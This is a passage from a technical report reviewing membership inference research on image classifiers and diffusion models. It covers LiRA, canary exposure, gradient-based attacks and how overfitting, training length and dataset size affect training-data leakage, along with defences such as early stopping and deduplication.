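The conversion in step 2 is there because the probabilities pile up near 0 and 1 and the losses are skewed. The converted scores are approximately normal, so the attacker needs to estimate only two means and two variances. Step 5 uses a likelihood ratio because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, it gives the highest possible TPR at any fixed FPR. LiRA only approximates this ideal, because it compares a single score and uses no other information about the model.

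Two invented examples show how the ratio corrects for difficulty. Let every standard deviation be 1.

| | Easy example | Hard example |
|---|---|---|
| Average score without it in training | 6.0 | −1.0 |
| Average score with it in training | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| Target model's score | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| Target model's loss | 0.002 | 0.049 |
| Likelihood ratio Λ | 1.02 | about 2,980 |

The easy example's low loss is almost no evidence of membership, because models that never trained on it have a loss almost as low. The hard example's loss is stronger evidence, because a model that had not trained on it would very rarely have a loss that low. A loss threshold attack would still rank the easy example as the more likely member, since its loss is 24 times lower.

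An attacker can use the same 256 reference models for every example in a large pool if each model trains on a random half of the pool, because about half of the models will then have trained on any given example. Carlini and colleagues also fed the models shifted and mirrored copies of each image, since training often uses such copies. A version of the attack that needs less compute uses only models trained without the example and measures how unusual the target's score would be for a non-member.

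They compared LiRA with earlier attacks on the same classifiers. Accuracy here is for equal numbers of members and non-members.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| Sablayrolles and colleagues | 56.3% | 1.7% | 69.1% | 7.4% |
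| Long and colleagues | 53.5% | 2.2% | 54.5% | 4.7% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

Long and colleagues' attack has the lowest accuracy in the table because it makes confident guesses only about outliers, but it is far better than the loss threshold attack at a low false positive rate. In LiRA, correcting for each example's difficulty raised the true positive rate on CIFAR-10 from 0% to 1.7%. Converting the scores and fitting normal curves raised it to 5.6%, and the extra image copies raised it to 8.4%.

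### The gap as a guide to exposure

Carlini and colleagues used LiRA, a stronger attack, to check how well overfitting predicts exposure. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with different architectures, sizes, training methods and image alterations, then compared each one's gap between training and test accuracy with LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR. More overfitted models were generally more exposed, but some models with identical gaps differed in exposure by a factor of 100. Models with higher test accuracy also tended to be more exposed.

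Comparing datasets also gave a mixed result. Classifiers for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CIFAR-100 all reached 100% accuracy in training, and 90%, 65% and 60% respectively on unseen images. LiRA's AUC rose with the gap between training and test accuracy, as the theory in the previous section suggests. But at low false positive rates, the CIFAR-10 models were easier to attack than the ImageNet models, even though their gap was much smaller. This may be because the ImageNet models had about twenty times as many training images.

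Within one model, exposure depends heavily on how unusual an example is, which the average gap between training and test loss does not show. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 unusual images to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and measured how far apart LiRA's two curves were for each image. The curves nearly coincided for most of the original images. They were somewhat further apart for similar photographs from another collection, and furthest apart for CIFAR-10 images given random wrong labels.

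A model with a larger gap between training and test accuracy can even be harder to attack. In *Membership Inference Attacks and Generalization*, Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2022) trained two kinds of network in various sizes on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with Shokri and colleagues' method. Across all the networks, the attack was more accurate when the gap was larger, but within each architecture, networks with a larger gap were harder to attack.

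The size and architecture of a network affect both its accuracy gap and its exposure to membership inference, so a simple correlation between the two doesn't isolate the effect of overfitting. Baluta and colleagues tried to separate the effects by comparing networks with the same number of parameters. In their data, moving from almost no accuracy gap to a gap of 91 points appeared to raise attack accuracy by 0.47, but the estimate fell to 0.30 after they adjusted for network size. Overfitting was still an important cause of exposure, but the raw comparison had overstated its effect by more than half.

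Holding the gap fixed can also hide a real part of the effect of size, because larger networks leak partly by overfitting more. In Baluta and colleagues' data, the estimated effect of size was 0.36, but 0.08 with the gap held fixed. They then applied this kind of analysis to six attacks and nine common explanations of why attacks work, each under two loss functions, and rejected 7 of the 18 resulting hypotheses. Their conclusions depend on assumptions about which variables can influence which. The conclusions also concern average attack accuracy, so they do not show what causes exposure at low false positive rates.

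### Memorisation before the validation loss rises

Developers often decide when to stop training by watching the validation loss, the average loss on examples held out from training. It usually falls at first and later rises, and the rise is a sign of overfitting. Memorisation can begin before the rise, so stopping training before the validation loss goes up may not prevent it.

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, tested this on a small language model with about 600,000 parameters, trained on financial news. They planted a "canary" in the training text: a sentence containing a random nine-digit number. After training, they ranked all one billion possible numbers by how probable the model found the sentence with each of them. Their measure, exposure, is

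exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted one)

An exposure of 3 means the canary ranks in the top eighth of the candidates, and the maximum, about 30, means it ranks first. Exposure also corrects for how hard the sentence is to predict, because it compares the canary's number with equally random numbers that the model never saw.

The model memorised the canary while it was still improving on unseen text. When it was trained on a tenth of the training text, the canary's exposure had reached 3 after one epoch and 8 after three. When it was trained on a twentieth, it overfitted quickly, and validation loss was lowest at epoch 10. Exposure peaked at the same epoch, and from then on the canary ranked first among the billion candidates. After thirty more epochs of overfitting, the exposure estimate was slightly lower.

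Common remedies for overfitting did not help in this experiment. A penalty on large parameters improved validation loss but left exposure unchanged. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, made no statistically significant difference. Differentially private training, which limits the influence of each example and adds noise, kept exposure at about 3 or below, but the best private model had a test loss about 10% higher than the ordinary one.

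A random number is an extreme case, since a model can predict it only by memorising it. But Carlini and colleagues also found that models memorised secrets already present in real data. They trained models on the emails of individual Enron employees, stopping training at the lowest validation loss, and recovered three of the ten credit card and social security numbers they tested for.

However, a rising validation loss is a late sign of overfitting as this report defines it. The generalisation gap opens as soon as the training loss falls below the validation loss, which can happen many epochs before the validation loss starts to rise. The canary experiments therefore show that stopping at the best validation loss does not prevent memorisation, but not that memorisation occurs in a model with no generalisation gap. The gap for the canary itself was very large.

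### LiRA on less overfitted models

Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, found that measures against overfitting removed most of LiRA's success, although much of it should remain if memorised outliers leak regardless of overfitting. They trained one set of classifiers as in the original LiRA experiments, and another with more varied image alterations, dropout and a stronger penalty on large parameters. For a further set, they briefly fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet, with similar precautions. They trained 256 models for each configuration and attacked every one, using the others as reference models.

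| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Generalisation gap | LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 99.9% | 93.6% | 0.22 | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10, less overfitting | 98.8% | 94.1% | 0.12 | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 98.7% | 97.0% | 0.04 | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100, original | 96.8% | 69.3% | 1.10 | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100, less overfitting | 79.8% | 68.2% | 0.40 | 3.1% |
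| CIFAR-100, pretrained | 92.7% | 83.6% | 0.28 | 2.4% |

Exposure fell sharply with almost no loss of accuracy, and the pretrained models were both more accurate and less exposed. This is strong evidence that overfitting accounts for much of LiRA's success on classifiers. However, a TPR of 2.7% is still 27 times the rate from guessing, and the rate for the pretrained CIFAR-10 models was five times that from guessing. All of these models retained some gap, so the results don't show whether a model with no gap would leak.

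Jebreel and Sánchez recommend the ratio of test loss to training loss as a warning sign. Across 41 configurations, they found that exposure generally rose with this ratio. In the original CIFAR-10 models, the test loss was 71 times the training loss, a gap that can't be seen in the accuracy figures. However, the ratio is not reliable for comparing datasets, since the original CIFAR-100 models had a ratio of only 10 but were more exposed than the CIFAR-10 models.

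The attacker's positive predictions also became less reliable. When members made up 1% of the population and the attacker used only reference models to set a threshold aiming for a 0.1% false-positive rate, 51% of the examples flagged for the original CIFAR-10 models were members. This fell to 22% with less overfitting and 5% with pretraining.

However, a weak result from LiRA does not show that other attacks would also do poorly. Bai, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning*, compared attacks on fine-tuned models and found LiRA the strongest in most settings. But the Inverse Hessian Attack, which uses the curvature of the loss, did better on a medical image dataset with plenty of training data.

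Which examples are exposed also depends partly on chance. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated their less overfitted CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times, changing only the random seed, and listed the images that LiRA flagged at a very strict threshold. Of the 4,833 images flagged in at least one run, only 367 were flagged in all 12. The ranking of images from most to least exposed was much more stable, with a rank correlation of about 0.83 between runs. An auditor can therefore use a single run to identify a broad group at higher risk, but cannot expect to find every vulnerable example. This instability does not protect people whose data was used to train a released model, because an attacker needs to succeed only against that model.

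## What did Carlini et al. find when they attacked diffusion models during training?

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) is mainly about extraction, which means getting an image generator to reproduce images from its training set. But Carlini et al. also trained their own diffusion models and ran membership inference attacks on them. The attacks identified most members of the training set, and they identified more as training went on and the generated images improved. Several things changed together during training, so it is hard to tell whether the better images had anything to do with the leak.

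### How the attack worked

Carlini et al. trained 16 models on CIFAR-10, each on a random half of its 50,000 images. The models were class-conditional, meaning a user can request a class such as "dog". They stopped training each model at its best FID, which averaged 3.5. Because the halves were random, members and non-members came from the same distribution, so dataset shift cannot explain the results. Each image was in the training set of about eight models, and an attacker targeting one model can use the other fifteen as reference models.

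They compared the loss threshold attack with LiRA, the attack based on reference models. Since a diffusion model's loss on an image depends on the timestep, they computed the losses at all 1,000 timesteps and ran LiRA on each. LiRA worked best between timesteps 50 and 300, and they used timestep 100 from then on.

Carlini et al. conjecture that the attack needs a moderate amount of noise. They suggest that with very little noise, the noisy image is so close to the original that the noise is easy to predict whether or not the model trained on that image, and that with a great deal of noise, the task is too difficult in either case. "Difficult" is not quite accurate, because the input at the last timesteps is almost pure noise, and a network that simply returned its input would have a small loss on any image. Having memorised an image helps the model little at those timesteps because too little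 of the image remains to identify it.

### Results on the finished models

At timestep 100, LiRA identified 71% of members at a 1% FPR. The table gives the AUC of each attack and its TPR at the stricter FPR of 0.1%.

| Attack | AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.613 | not given |
| LiRA, one noise draw | 0.982 | 7% |
| LiRA, average of 20 noise draws | 0.997 | 29% |
| LiRA, 20 noise draws, with mirrored images | 0.997 | 44% |

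The loss threshold attack did only a little better than guessing, although it used the same kind of loss as LiRA. If the scores of members and non-members followed normal distributions with equal spread, the loss threshold attack's AUC of 0.613 would mean their averages were 0.4 standard deviations apart, and LiRA's AUC of 0.982 would mean they were 3.0 apart. Using a single threshold for all images therefore missed most of the evidence of membership, because some images are much easier to denoise than others. Under the same assumption, LiRA would have a TPR of 74% at 1% FPR, close to the measured 71%. At 0.1% FPR, its TPR would be 45%, far above the measured 7%, so a few non-members must have had much more member-like scores than a normal distribution would produce.

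Averaging over more draws raised the TPR at 0.1% FPR from 7% with one draw to 21% with five, 26% with ten and 29% with twenty, so additional draws helped less and less. Adding mirrored copies of each image raised the TPR to 44%. If 1% of the images an attacker tests are members, the improvement from 7% to 44% would raise the share of flagged images that are members from about 41% to about 82%.

Nasr and colleagues contrast the 71% with the best image classifiers trained on the same data, for which LiRA's TPR at 1% FPR is below 20%. They suggest this may be partly because developers often train diffusion models for far longer than classifiers. At 0.1% FPR, however, LiRA with one noise draw identified 7% of the diffusion models' members, less than the 8.4% identified for a CIFAR-10 classifier in the original LiRA experiments. The diffusion models were clearly more exposed at that rate only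 after the averaging.

The leak was also unusually widespread. As with classifiers, outliers were the easiest images to attack, but the attack succeeded only slightly more often on them (95.6%) than on the most typical images (94.1%). Duplicates were the hardest, because when one copy of a picture is in the training set and an identical copy is not, there is no clear answer to whether the model trained on that picture.

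### Attack success during training

Carlini et al. attacked models at different points in training. At a 1% false positive rate, the true positive rate of their LiRA-style attack rose from 7% to nearly 100% as FID improved from roughly 8 to roughly 4. Their plot has FID on the horizontal axis and shows training time only by the colour of the points, which marks the number of updates, up to about three million. They call the result concerning because it suggests that "stronger diffusion models of the future may be even less private".

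They do not say which version of the attack produced this plot, or why it ends near 100% when LiRA with one noise draw caught 71%. Longer training is an unlikely reason, because the 71% comes from models stopped at their best FID and the plot also ends at its lowest FID. They probably used the stronger attack, with averaging and mirrored images. A related plot in the appendix supports this: the attack on its last checkpoint has an AUC of 0.997, the same as the stronger attack in the table above.

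The appendix also reports attack success at different amounts of training, which is more useful for understanding overfitting. In this table, exposures per example are the number of images processed divided by the 25,000 images in each training set.

| Images processed | Exposures per example | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 200 | 0.742 | 5% |
| 102 million | 4,080 | 0.997 | 99% |

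According to Nasr and colleagues, attacks are always perfect on an example that training has processed more than 2,000 times. They say this much training is common. For instance, an OpenAI model trained on CIFAR-10 processed 64 million images. In the researchers' own experiment, the TPR was above 95% after the same number of images.

That comparison makes OpenAI's model look more exposed than the experiment can show. OpenAI's developers trained on all 50,000 images, so 64 million processed images amount to 1,280 exposures per image. The experiment's models trained on half as many images, so the same total means 2,560 exposures per image. A fairer comparison is with those models at 32 million processed images, when exposures per image also equal 1,280, though even that ignores any protection from the larger training set.

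Nasr and colleagues do not report training and test losses for these models, so the size of the generalisation gap is unknown at every checkpoint. They had the data to estimate it at timestep 100, because each image was a member for some models and a non-member for others. The estimate would be the average difference between an image's losses in the two cases, taken over all images. The attack could have succeeded even if the gap was small, because LiRA compares losses on the same image and a small drop is enough if it is consistent. The experiment therefore shows that exposure grew with training, but not how much overfitting was needed to produce it.

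### Does better image quality cause the leak?

The warning about stronger future models depends on the assumption that improving a model's quality makes it leak more. Nasr and colleagues base this assumption on earlier work on language models, in which better models were often easier to attack, perhaps because they extract more information from the same training data.

Better image quality, as measured by FID, cannot directly make a loss-based attack more successful, because the attack never uses generated images. Changing the number of denoising steps used to generate each image can change a model's FID without changing any of its losses. The claim must therefore be that a network that models images better also stores more about individual images.

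The paper's own results give only mixed support for that, because models with similar image quality differed a great deal in how much they leaked. Models trained without class labels reached about the same FID as the class-conditional ones, but LiRA identified 55% of their members at 1% FPR, compared with 71% for the class-conditional models. In another experiment, the team trained models with 25 million to 130 million parameters to a similar FID. The TPR at 5% FPR was 17.3% for the smallest and 42.6% for the largest, although it did not rise with every increase in size.

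A comparison with generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator, supports the idea even less. A GAN has two networks, a generator and a discriminator that learns to tell generated images from real ones. Only the discriminator sees the training images directly. Nasr and colleagues trained 256 GANs of each of three types on random halves of CIFAR-10 and ran LiRA on the discriminator's loss.

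| Model | Average FID | LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 3.7 | 10.9% |
| BigGAN | 7.7 | 41.8% |
| MHGAN | 7.9 | 25.8% |
| Diffusion model, strongest attack | 3.5 | 44% |

Carlini et al. conclude that diffusion models are less private than GANs, citing a TPR of 50% for diffusion models and less than 30% for GANs. Their plots show a smaller gap, with 44% for diffusion models and 41.8% for BigGAN. Among the GANs, the type with the best images was by far the least exposed. BigGAN, the most exposed, was also the one they trained for longer than its standard settings to improve its images.

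Carlini et al. found a similar pattern when they looked for copied training images among a million outputs from each of seven existing generators. Two diffusion models reproduced 301 and 232 training images. StyleGAN-ADA, which had the same FID as the first diffusion model, reproduced 150, and four weaker GANs reproduced between 49 and 95. Carlini et al. took this as a sign that better generators memorise more. Among the GANs, though, the evidence for this comes mostly from StyleGAN-ADA, since the GAN with the second-best FID (4.6) reproduced fewer images than one with an FID of 11.3.

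In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) later trained diffusion models on between 2,048 and 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. Larger training sets delayed memorisation and improved the best image quality reached before it began. Larger networks also produced better images but started memorising sooner. Improving a model with more data may therefore make it safer, but adding parameters may make it leak more. The prediction about future models depends on which of these changes developers make, and they usually make both.

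### Do repeated passes cause both?

A simpler explanation is that training both improved the images and made members easier to identify. Each additional update in the paper's experiment used the same 25,000 images, so it could improve the generated images while also widening the loss gap between members and non-members. Attack success and FID would then be correlated even if neither affected the other.

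This fits both the appendix results and the way diffusion models learn. Each time the model trains on an image, it uses one random timestep, so training on the image 2,000 times uses timestep 100 only about twice, but timesteps between 50 and 300 about 500 times. The low loss at timestep 100 probably comes mostly from training on nearby timesteps with different noise. A diffusion model may therefore need many more passes than a classifier before its loss on an individual image drops detectably, and diffusion models are usually trained for that many passes.

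If training time drives both changes, one should be able to finish before the other starts. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, using small greyscale photographs of faces. The FID reached its minimum after about 100,000 updates, whatever the size of the training set. With more training images, the training and test losses separated later, and copying began after that. With enough images, the losses were still almost identical when the model reached its best FID, so good images do not require a large generalisation gap. However, Bonnaire and colleagues did not run a membership inference attack, and LiRA might have detected a gap too small to see in the average losses.

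They also found that the number of exposures does not fully explain when memorisation starts. In one set of experiments, every update used the whole training set, so after the same number of updates, all the models had processed each of their images equally often. Models with more training images still memorised later. The researchers conclude that repetition itself is not the cause, and that a larger training set changes what the model tends to learn.

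This agrees with Liu and colleagues' gradient calculation, in which the generalisation gap grows more slowly per update when the training set is larger. Repeated passes still widen the gap, but 2,000 passes should widen it less for a large training set than for a small one. The figure of 2,000 exposures therefore applies to training sets of 25,000 small images and should not serve as a general safety limit.

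### Can FID distinguish quality from copying?

Third, part of the improvement in FID may have come from memorisation, since a generator that copies its training images scores very well. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023) found that diffusion models that memorised more of their training data tended to have a lower (better) FID. In the image-generation competition described in *On Training Sample Memorization*, the correlation between FID and a measure of distance from the training images was above 0.95 across 500 legitimate entries. Some correlation is natural, as that report acknowledges, since a good generator should produce images that resemble real ones, including those in its training set.

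Measuring FID against test images might seem to solve the problem, but it does not. The square root of FID behaves like an ordinary distance, so it obeys the triangle inequality:

|√FID(generated, training) − √FID(generated, test)| ≤ √FID(training, test)

The training and test images come from the same distribution, so the right-hand side is small when both sets are large. The two scores on the left must then be nearly equal for any generator. A generator that reproduced its whole training set would score about as well against the test images as a fresh set of real photographs would.

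Marion and Wu measured FID against both training and test images while their models went from producing new images to producing copies, and the two scores stayed almost the same throughout. Earlier, *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* (2019) also compared the two scores, for other kinds of image generator, and found that they did not reveal memorisation. It detected memorisation by measuring how closely the generator could be made to reproduce a given training image compared with an unseen one.

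In Marion and Wu's CIFAR-10 experiments, FID was also a poor guide to how far training had progressed. It fell, rose and then fell again against both sets of images, so a model could have the same FID before and after it began to memorise. They could not explain this pattern and did not see it in similar experiments on ImageNet. Where it occurs, a plot of attack success against FID can show two very different stages of training at the same FID.

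The plot of attack success against FID uses generators trained on CIFAR-10, and the close relationship it shows may not hold for generators trained on larger datasets. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* tested a Fréchet distance based on a newer image-recognition network and found that the generators with the best scores were not memorising their training data, except on CIFAR-10.

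Still, copying probably explains little of the fall in FID in the original experiment. Nasr and colleagues generated about a million images from 16 models with an FID below 4 and found copies of 1,280 different training images, or 2.5% of CIFAR-10. Some of these appeared more than once, so the share of copies among the outputs is unknown, but LiRA had identified 71% of members in similar models. Membership can evidently leak long before a model starts to reproduce its training images. *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models via Basin Geometry* (Verma, Dileep and colleagues, 2026) reports that a different membership test also became effective well before copies were common among the generated images. The test's AUC on a model of faces rose from 0.522 to 0.887 and then 1.000 during training.

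The evidence therefore best supports training time as the common cause, with the sizes of the training set and network determining how quickly the leak develops. FID does not detect copying, so the plot should not be treated as a measurement of quality alone, but this does not explain why the attack succeeds.

### How could an experiment separate these explanations?

One approach is to train a single model on a large collection in which some images appear once and others 10, 100 or 1,000 times, and then attack each group. Every group would share the same network and FID, so if images were assigned to groups at random, a difference in vulnerability between groups could come only from repetition.

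Nasr and colleagues ran a similar test with canaries made of random noise, which they inserted into the training set between 1 and 64 times. Some canaries reached the highest possible exposure score after only two insertions, and exposure did not rise steadily with more. However, they reported only the most exposed canary for each number of copies, so the results are weak evidence about a typical photograph. Their extraction attack on Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, also suggests that repetition matters, since most of the images it recovered had at least 100 near-copies in the training set. But they deliberately searched for images with many copies, so this result overstates the connection.

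A second experiment could change the size of the training set while keeping the number of passes over it fixed. The model with more data should produce better images. It should also be easier to attack if leakage follows from quality, but harder if leakage follows from overfitting, so even a moderately precise measurement could decide between the two explanations. The attacker would need separate reference models for each size, trained in the same way as the target, so that a weaker attack would not be mistaken for a safer model.

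Researchers could test how much copying contributes to FID by replacing near-copies among the generated images at each checkpoint with other outputs and recalculating the score. If the FID hardly changed, copying could not explain its improvement. They should also record the average training and test losses at the timestep used in the attack, which would show how large the generalisation gap was at each level of attack success.

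## How do training time and dataset size change the exposure of diffusion models?

Diffusion models are harder to attack when they have more training images and easier to attack when they train for longer. Several teams have measured one or both effects. But in the main experiments on dataset size, every model processed the same total number of images, so models with larger training sets also trained on each image fewer times. One theory of memorisation in diffusion models suggests that this matters, because memorisation begins after a certain number of updates per training image.

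### Experiments on dataset size

In *Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models*, Matsumoto, Miura and Yanai (2023) ran the loss threshold attack on diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They also trained DCGAN, an early GAN, and attacked it with LOGAN, an existing method that uses the discriminator's output. They trained for more epochs on smaller training sets to keep the total number of processed images the same. The diffusion models trained for 500 epochs on 12,000 images, 1,000 on 6,000 and 10,000 on 600.

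| Model | Training images | CIFAR-10: AUC | CIFAR-10: TPR at 1% FPR | Faces: AUC | Faces: TPR at 1% FPR | Faces: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 12,000 | 0.552 | 1.5% | 0.635 | 2.9% | 13.9 |
| Diffusion | 6,000 | 0.801 | 5.7% | 0.973 | 65.3% | 16.6 |
| Diffusion | 600 | 1.000 | 100% | 1.000 | 100% | 33.9 |
| GAN | 12,000 | 0.778 | 6.5% | 0.699 | 2.6% | 25.5 |
| GAN | 6,000 | 0.983 | 69.8% | 0.776 | 8.3% | 32.0 |
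| GAN | 600 | 1.000 | 99.5% | 0.940 | 19.8% | 227.5 |

Halving the number of training faces raised the attack's true positive rate against the diffusion model from 3% to 65%. The models trained on more data were less exposed and also produced better images, which is evidence against the idea that better image quality itself exposes the training set.

Neither the diffusion model nor the GAN consistently leaked more. On faces, the diffusion model leaked more with 600 or 6,000 images but had a slightly lower AUC with 12,000. On CIFAR-10, the GAN leaked more with 6,000 and 12,000 images, and both models were almost completely exposed with 600. The attacks on the two models use different information, which may explain part of the difference.

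Matsumoto and colleagues also varied the number of epochs alone, from 300 to 700. The attack's AUC against the diffusion model rose roughly linearly, and they suggest that a developer could use such a line to estimate how many epochs are safe. This would be risky with a loss threshold attack, because a number of epochs that looks safe against one attack may be unsafe against another. On the finished models of Carlini et al., the loss threshold attack did little better than guessing, while LiRA was very successful.

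When models were trained on 6,000 or more images, an attacker who could see only generated images did no better than guessing. With 600 training images, the attack's AUC was 0.931 on CIFAR-10 and 0.762 on faces. The attack also became stronger when each image was generated with more denoising steps. On faces, going from 10 steps to 50 improved the FID from 101 to 12 and raised the AUC from 0.539 to 0.966. Better images can therefore help an attacker who compares them with a suspected training image, but they don't affect an attack that uses the loss.

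Hu and Pang (2023), in *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models*, trained models on 1,000, 10,000 and 30,000 photographs of faces, with 500,000 updates each. They also used a loss threshold, and at timestep 200 it gave these results:

| Training images | TPR at 10% FPR | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 57.9 |
| 10,000 | over 65% | 34.3 |
| 30,000 | about 15% | 24.1 |

Guessing would give 10%, so the attack barely worked on the largest set. On the smallest set, it perfectly separated all the members from an equal number of non-members. Hu and Pang report this as a TPR of 100% at an FPR of 0.01%, but 1,000 non-members are too few to measure a rate that low, since a single false positive would give an FPR of 0.1%.

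With the number of updates fixed, each image in the set of 1,000 was used in training up to 30 times as often as one in the set of 30,000. Neither experiment can show whether a larger training set would reduce exposure if each image were used equally often.

### An attack that uses gradients

A loss threshold also misses information that an attacker with full access to the model can use. *White-box Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack called GSA, which uses the gradient of the loss.

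1. The attacker adds noise to the image at ten evenly spaced timesteps and computes the model's loss at each.
2. The attacker computes how these losses change with each of the model's parameters.
3. For each layer of the network, the attacker reduces this gradient to one number, its squared length.
4. A classifier trained on the same numbers from reference models decides whether the image was a member.

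Training has already adjusted the parameters to fit members, so a member should need less further adjustment. Two images with the same loss can still have different gradients.

Against a model trained for 400 epochs on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, one version of GSA had an AUC of 0.999 and a TPR of 99.7% at 1% FPR. A classifier that used only the losses had an AUC of 0.909 and a TPR of 13.8%. LiRA, with the same small number of reference models, had an AUC of 0.71. A developer who tests only loss-based attacks could therefore badly underestimate the model's exposure.

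GSA became more accurate as the target and reference models trained for more epochs. Pang and colleagues then fixed the target at 200 epochs and varied only how long the reference models trained. The attack worked best when the reference models had trained for about as long as the target, and it got worse if they trained for much longer. An attacker uses the reference models to learn what a member's gradient looks like, and what they learn applies poorly to the target if the reference models fit their data much more closely than the target does.

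However, the length of the target's training can matter more than how closely the reference models' training matches it. In a test on Imagen, a text-to-image model, the reference models were trained for 200,000 updates. The attack was correct 60.7% of the time on a target trained for the same number of updates, and 84.9% of the time on a target trained for 400,000.

### Two training times

Bonnaire and colleagues, whose models produced good images before they began to copy, also measured how the start of copying depends on the size of the training set. For their standard network and n training images, the two times were

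good images: about 100,000 updates

copying: about 300 × n updates

This happens because a model would reach the lowest possible training loss at low noise by moving every noisy image towards the nearest training image, and such a model could generate only copies. A network reaches this solution slowly because it first learns broad patterns that many images share, and only later learns the sharp corrections that apply to single images.

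Bonnaire and colleagues derived the two times mathematically for a simplified network in which only the last layer learns. There, training removes the error in each pattern at its own rate:

remaining error = initial error × e^(−λτ)

where τ is the training time and λ measures how quickly the network learns the pattern. Learning takes a time of roughly 1/λ. The patterns shared across the data have values of λ that do not depend on n, whereas those specific to the training sample have values that shrink roughly as 1/n.

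Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, 2025) found the same dependence on n for a broader class of simplified models. Each image makes up 1/n of the training data, so the correction specific to it has only 1/n of the influence on training.

The published figures fit the rule fairly well. With 1,024 training images, copying should begin after about 307,000 updates. The model made no copies at 190,000 updates, and 47% of its output was copied at 1.62 million. With about 330 training images, copying would begin just as the model's output became good, and with fewer it would begin earlier. Doubling the width of the network roughly halved both the time to good output and the time to copying.

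Favero and colleagues found a similar pattern in much larger networks, trained on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, and in a diffusion model for text. They measured the onset of memorisation as the point where the generalisation gap passed a fixed threshold, so their result is relevant to loss-based attacks as well as to copying. A line fitted to training sets of up to 2,048 images predicted the onset for 16,384 images to within 12%.

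### What doubling the data does

Suppose a developer doubles the training set from 1,024 to 2,048 images and keeps processing 512 images per update, as in the main experiments of Bonnaire and colleagues.

| | 1,024 images | 2,048 images |
|---|---|---|
| Good images appear | 100,000 updates | 100,000 updates |
| Copying begins | 307,000 updates | 614,000 updates |
| Time between the two | 207,000 updates | 514,000 updates |
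| Passes per image when copying begins | about 154,000 | about 154,000 |

The safe period becomes two and a half times as long. If the developer stops after 400,000 updates, only the smaller training set leads to copying.

The last row shows that this protection disappears if the developer doubles the data but keeps the number of epochs the same. An epoch over twice as many images takes twice as many updates, so copying still begins after the same number of epochs. Liu and colleagues' formula for the generalisation gap leads to the same conclusion. The gap grows by ηV/n per update, and an epoch has n/B updates of B images each, so the gap grows by ηV/B per epoch whatever the size of the training set.

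This qualifies the earlier conclusion that 2,000 passes should do less harm with a larger training set. The experiment behind that conclusion used the whole training set for every update, so the number of images per update grew with the data. In this theory, the harm depends on the number of updates per training image, so with a fixed number of images per update, 2,000 passes may be about as harmful for a large set as for a small one. Favero and colleagues found in simple networks that the onset hardly changed whether each update used a few images or all of them.

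The figure of 300 updates per image is not a general rule. It implies about 154,000 passes before copying begins, but Carlini et al. identified almost every member after about 4,000 passes. Membership leaks before copying begins, and the training methods also differed. Bonnaire and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next. In tests on artificial data, they found that Adam, the more common method, reached both stages in far fewer updates. A developer would have to measure when copying begins for each training setup.

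### Early stopping

The simplest defence is to stop training before memorisation begins. With enough data, this need not reduce image quality. Favero and colleagues trained a network with about 500 million parameters on 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. It reached its best FID, 5.4, at about the time memorisation began, and none of the images it generated then were copies. Further training made the FID worse.

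With too little data, a diffusion model starts copying its training examples before it has learned all the rules behind them, so stopping early to avoid copying leaves its output incoherent. Favero and colleagues showed this with strings from an artificial grammar with five levels of rules. The model needed about 10,000 examples to learn all the rules but received 1,024. Before it began memorising, it learned only the lower-level rules, which govern short stretches of a string. Its strings obeyed the highest-level rules only once it had started copying.

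Early stopping also protects much less against membership inference than against copying. Carlini et al. stopped training at the best FID, and LiRA still identified most members. Stopping early enough to prevent this would have made the images considerably worse.

### More data and fewer duplicates

Adding data delays memorisation if the number of updates stays the same or grows more slowly than the training set. It may also make full memorisation impossible, because a network with a limited number of parameters cannot store an unlimited number of images. However, in the simplified network that Bonnaire and colleagues analysed, a small generalisation gap remained even when full memorisation was impossible, so membership could still leak.

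Duplicates have the opposite effect. An image that appears ten times in a training set of 10,000 makes up 1/1,000 of the data instead of 1/10,000, so by the argument of Favero and colleagues, the model should memorise it about ten times sooner. Removing the extra copies would eliminate this added exposure, but it would do little to protect an image that appears only once. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of safety research on diffusion models, includes removing duplicates among the defences against memorisation.

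### Distillation, augmentation and partial training

Distillation means training a new model, the student, on the output of an existing one, the teacher. To protect membership, a developer can split the training set in two and train a teacher on each half. For each image, the student learns to match the teacher that was not trained on it, so the student is less likely to give that image an unusually low loss. *Responsible Diffusion* lists a related method that splits the data, DualMD, and describes it as more effective for text-to-image models. However, each teacher has only half the data, which by the theory above also makes it memorise sooner.

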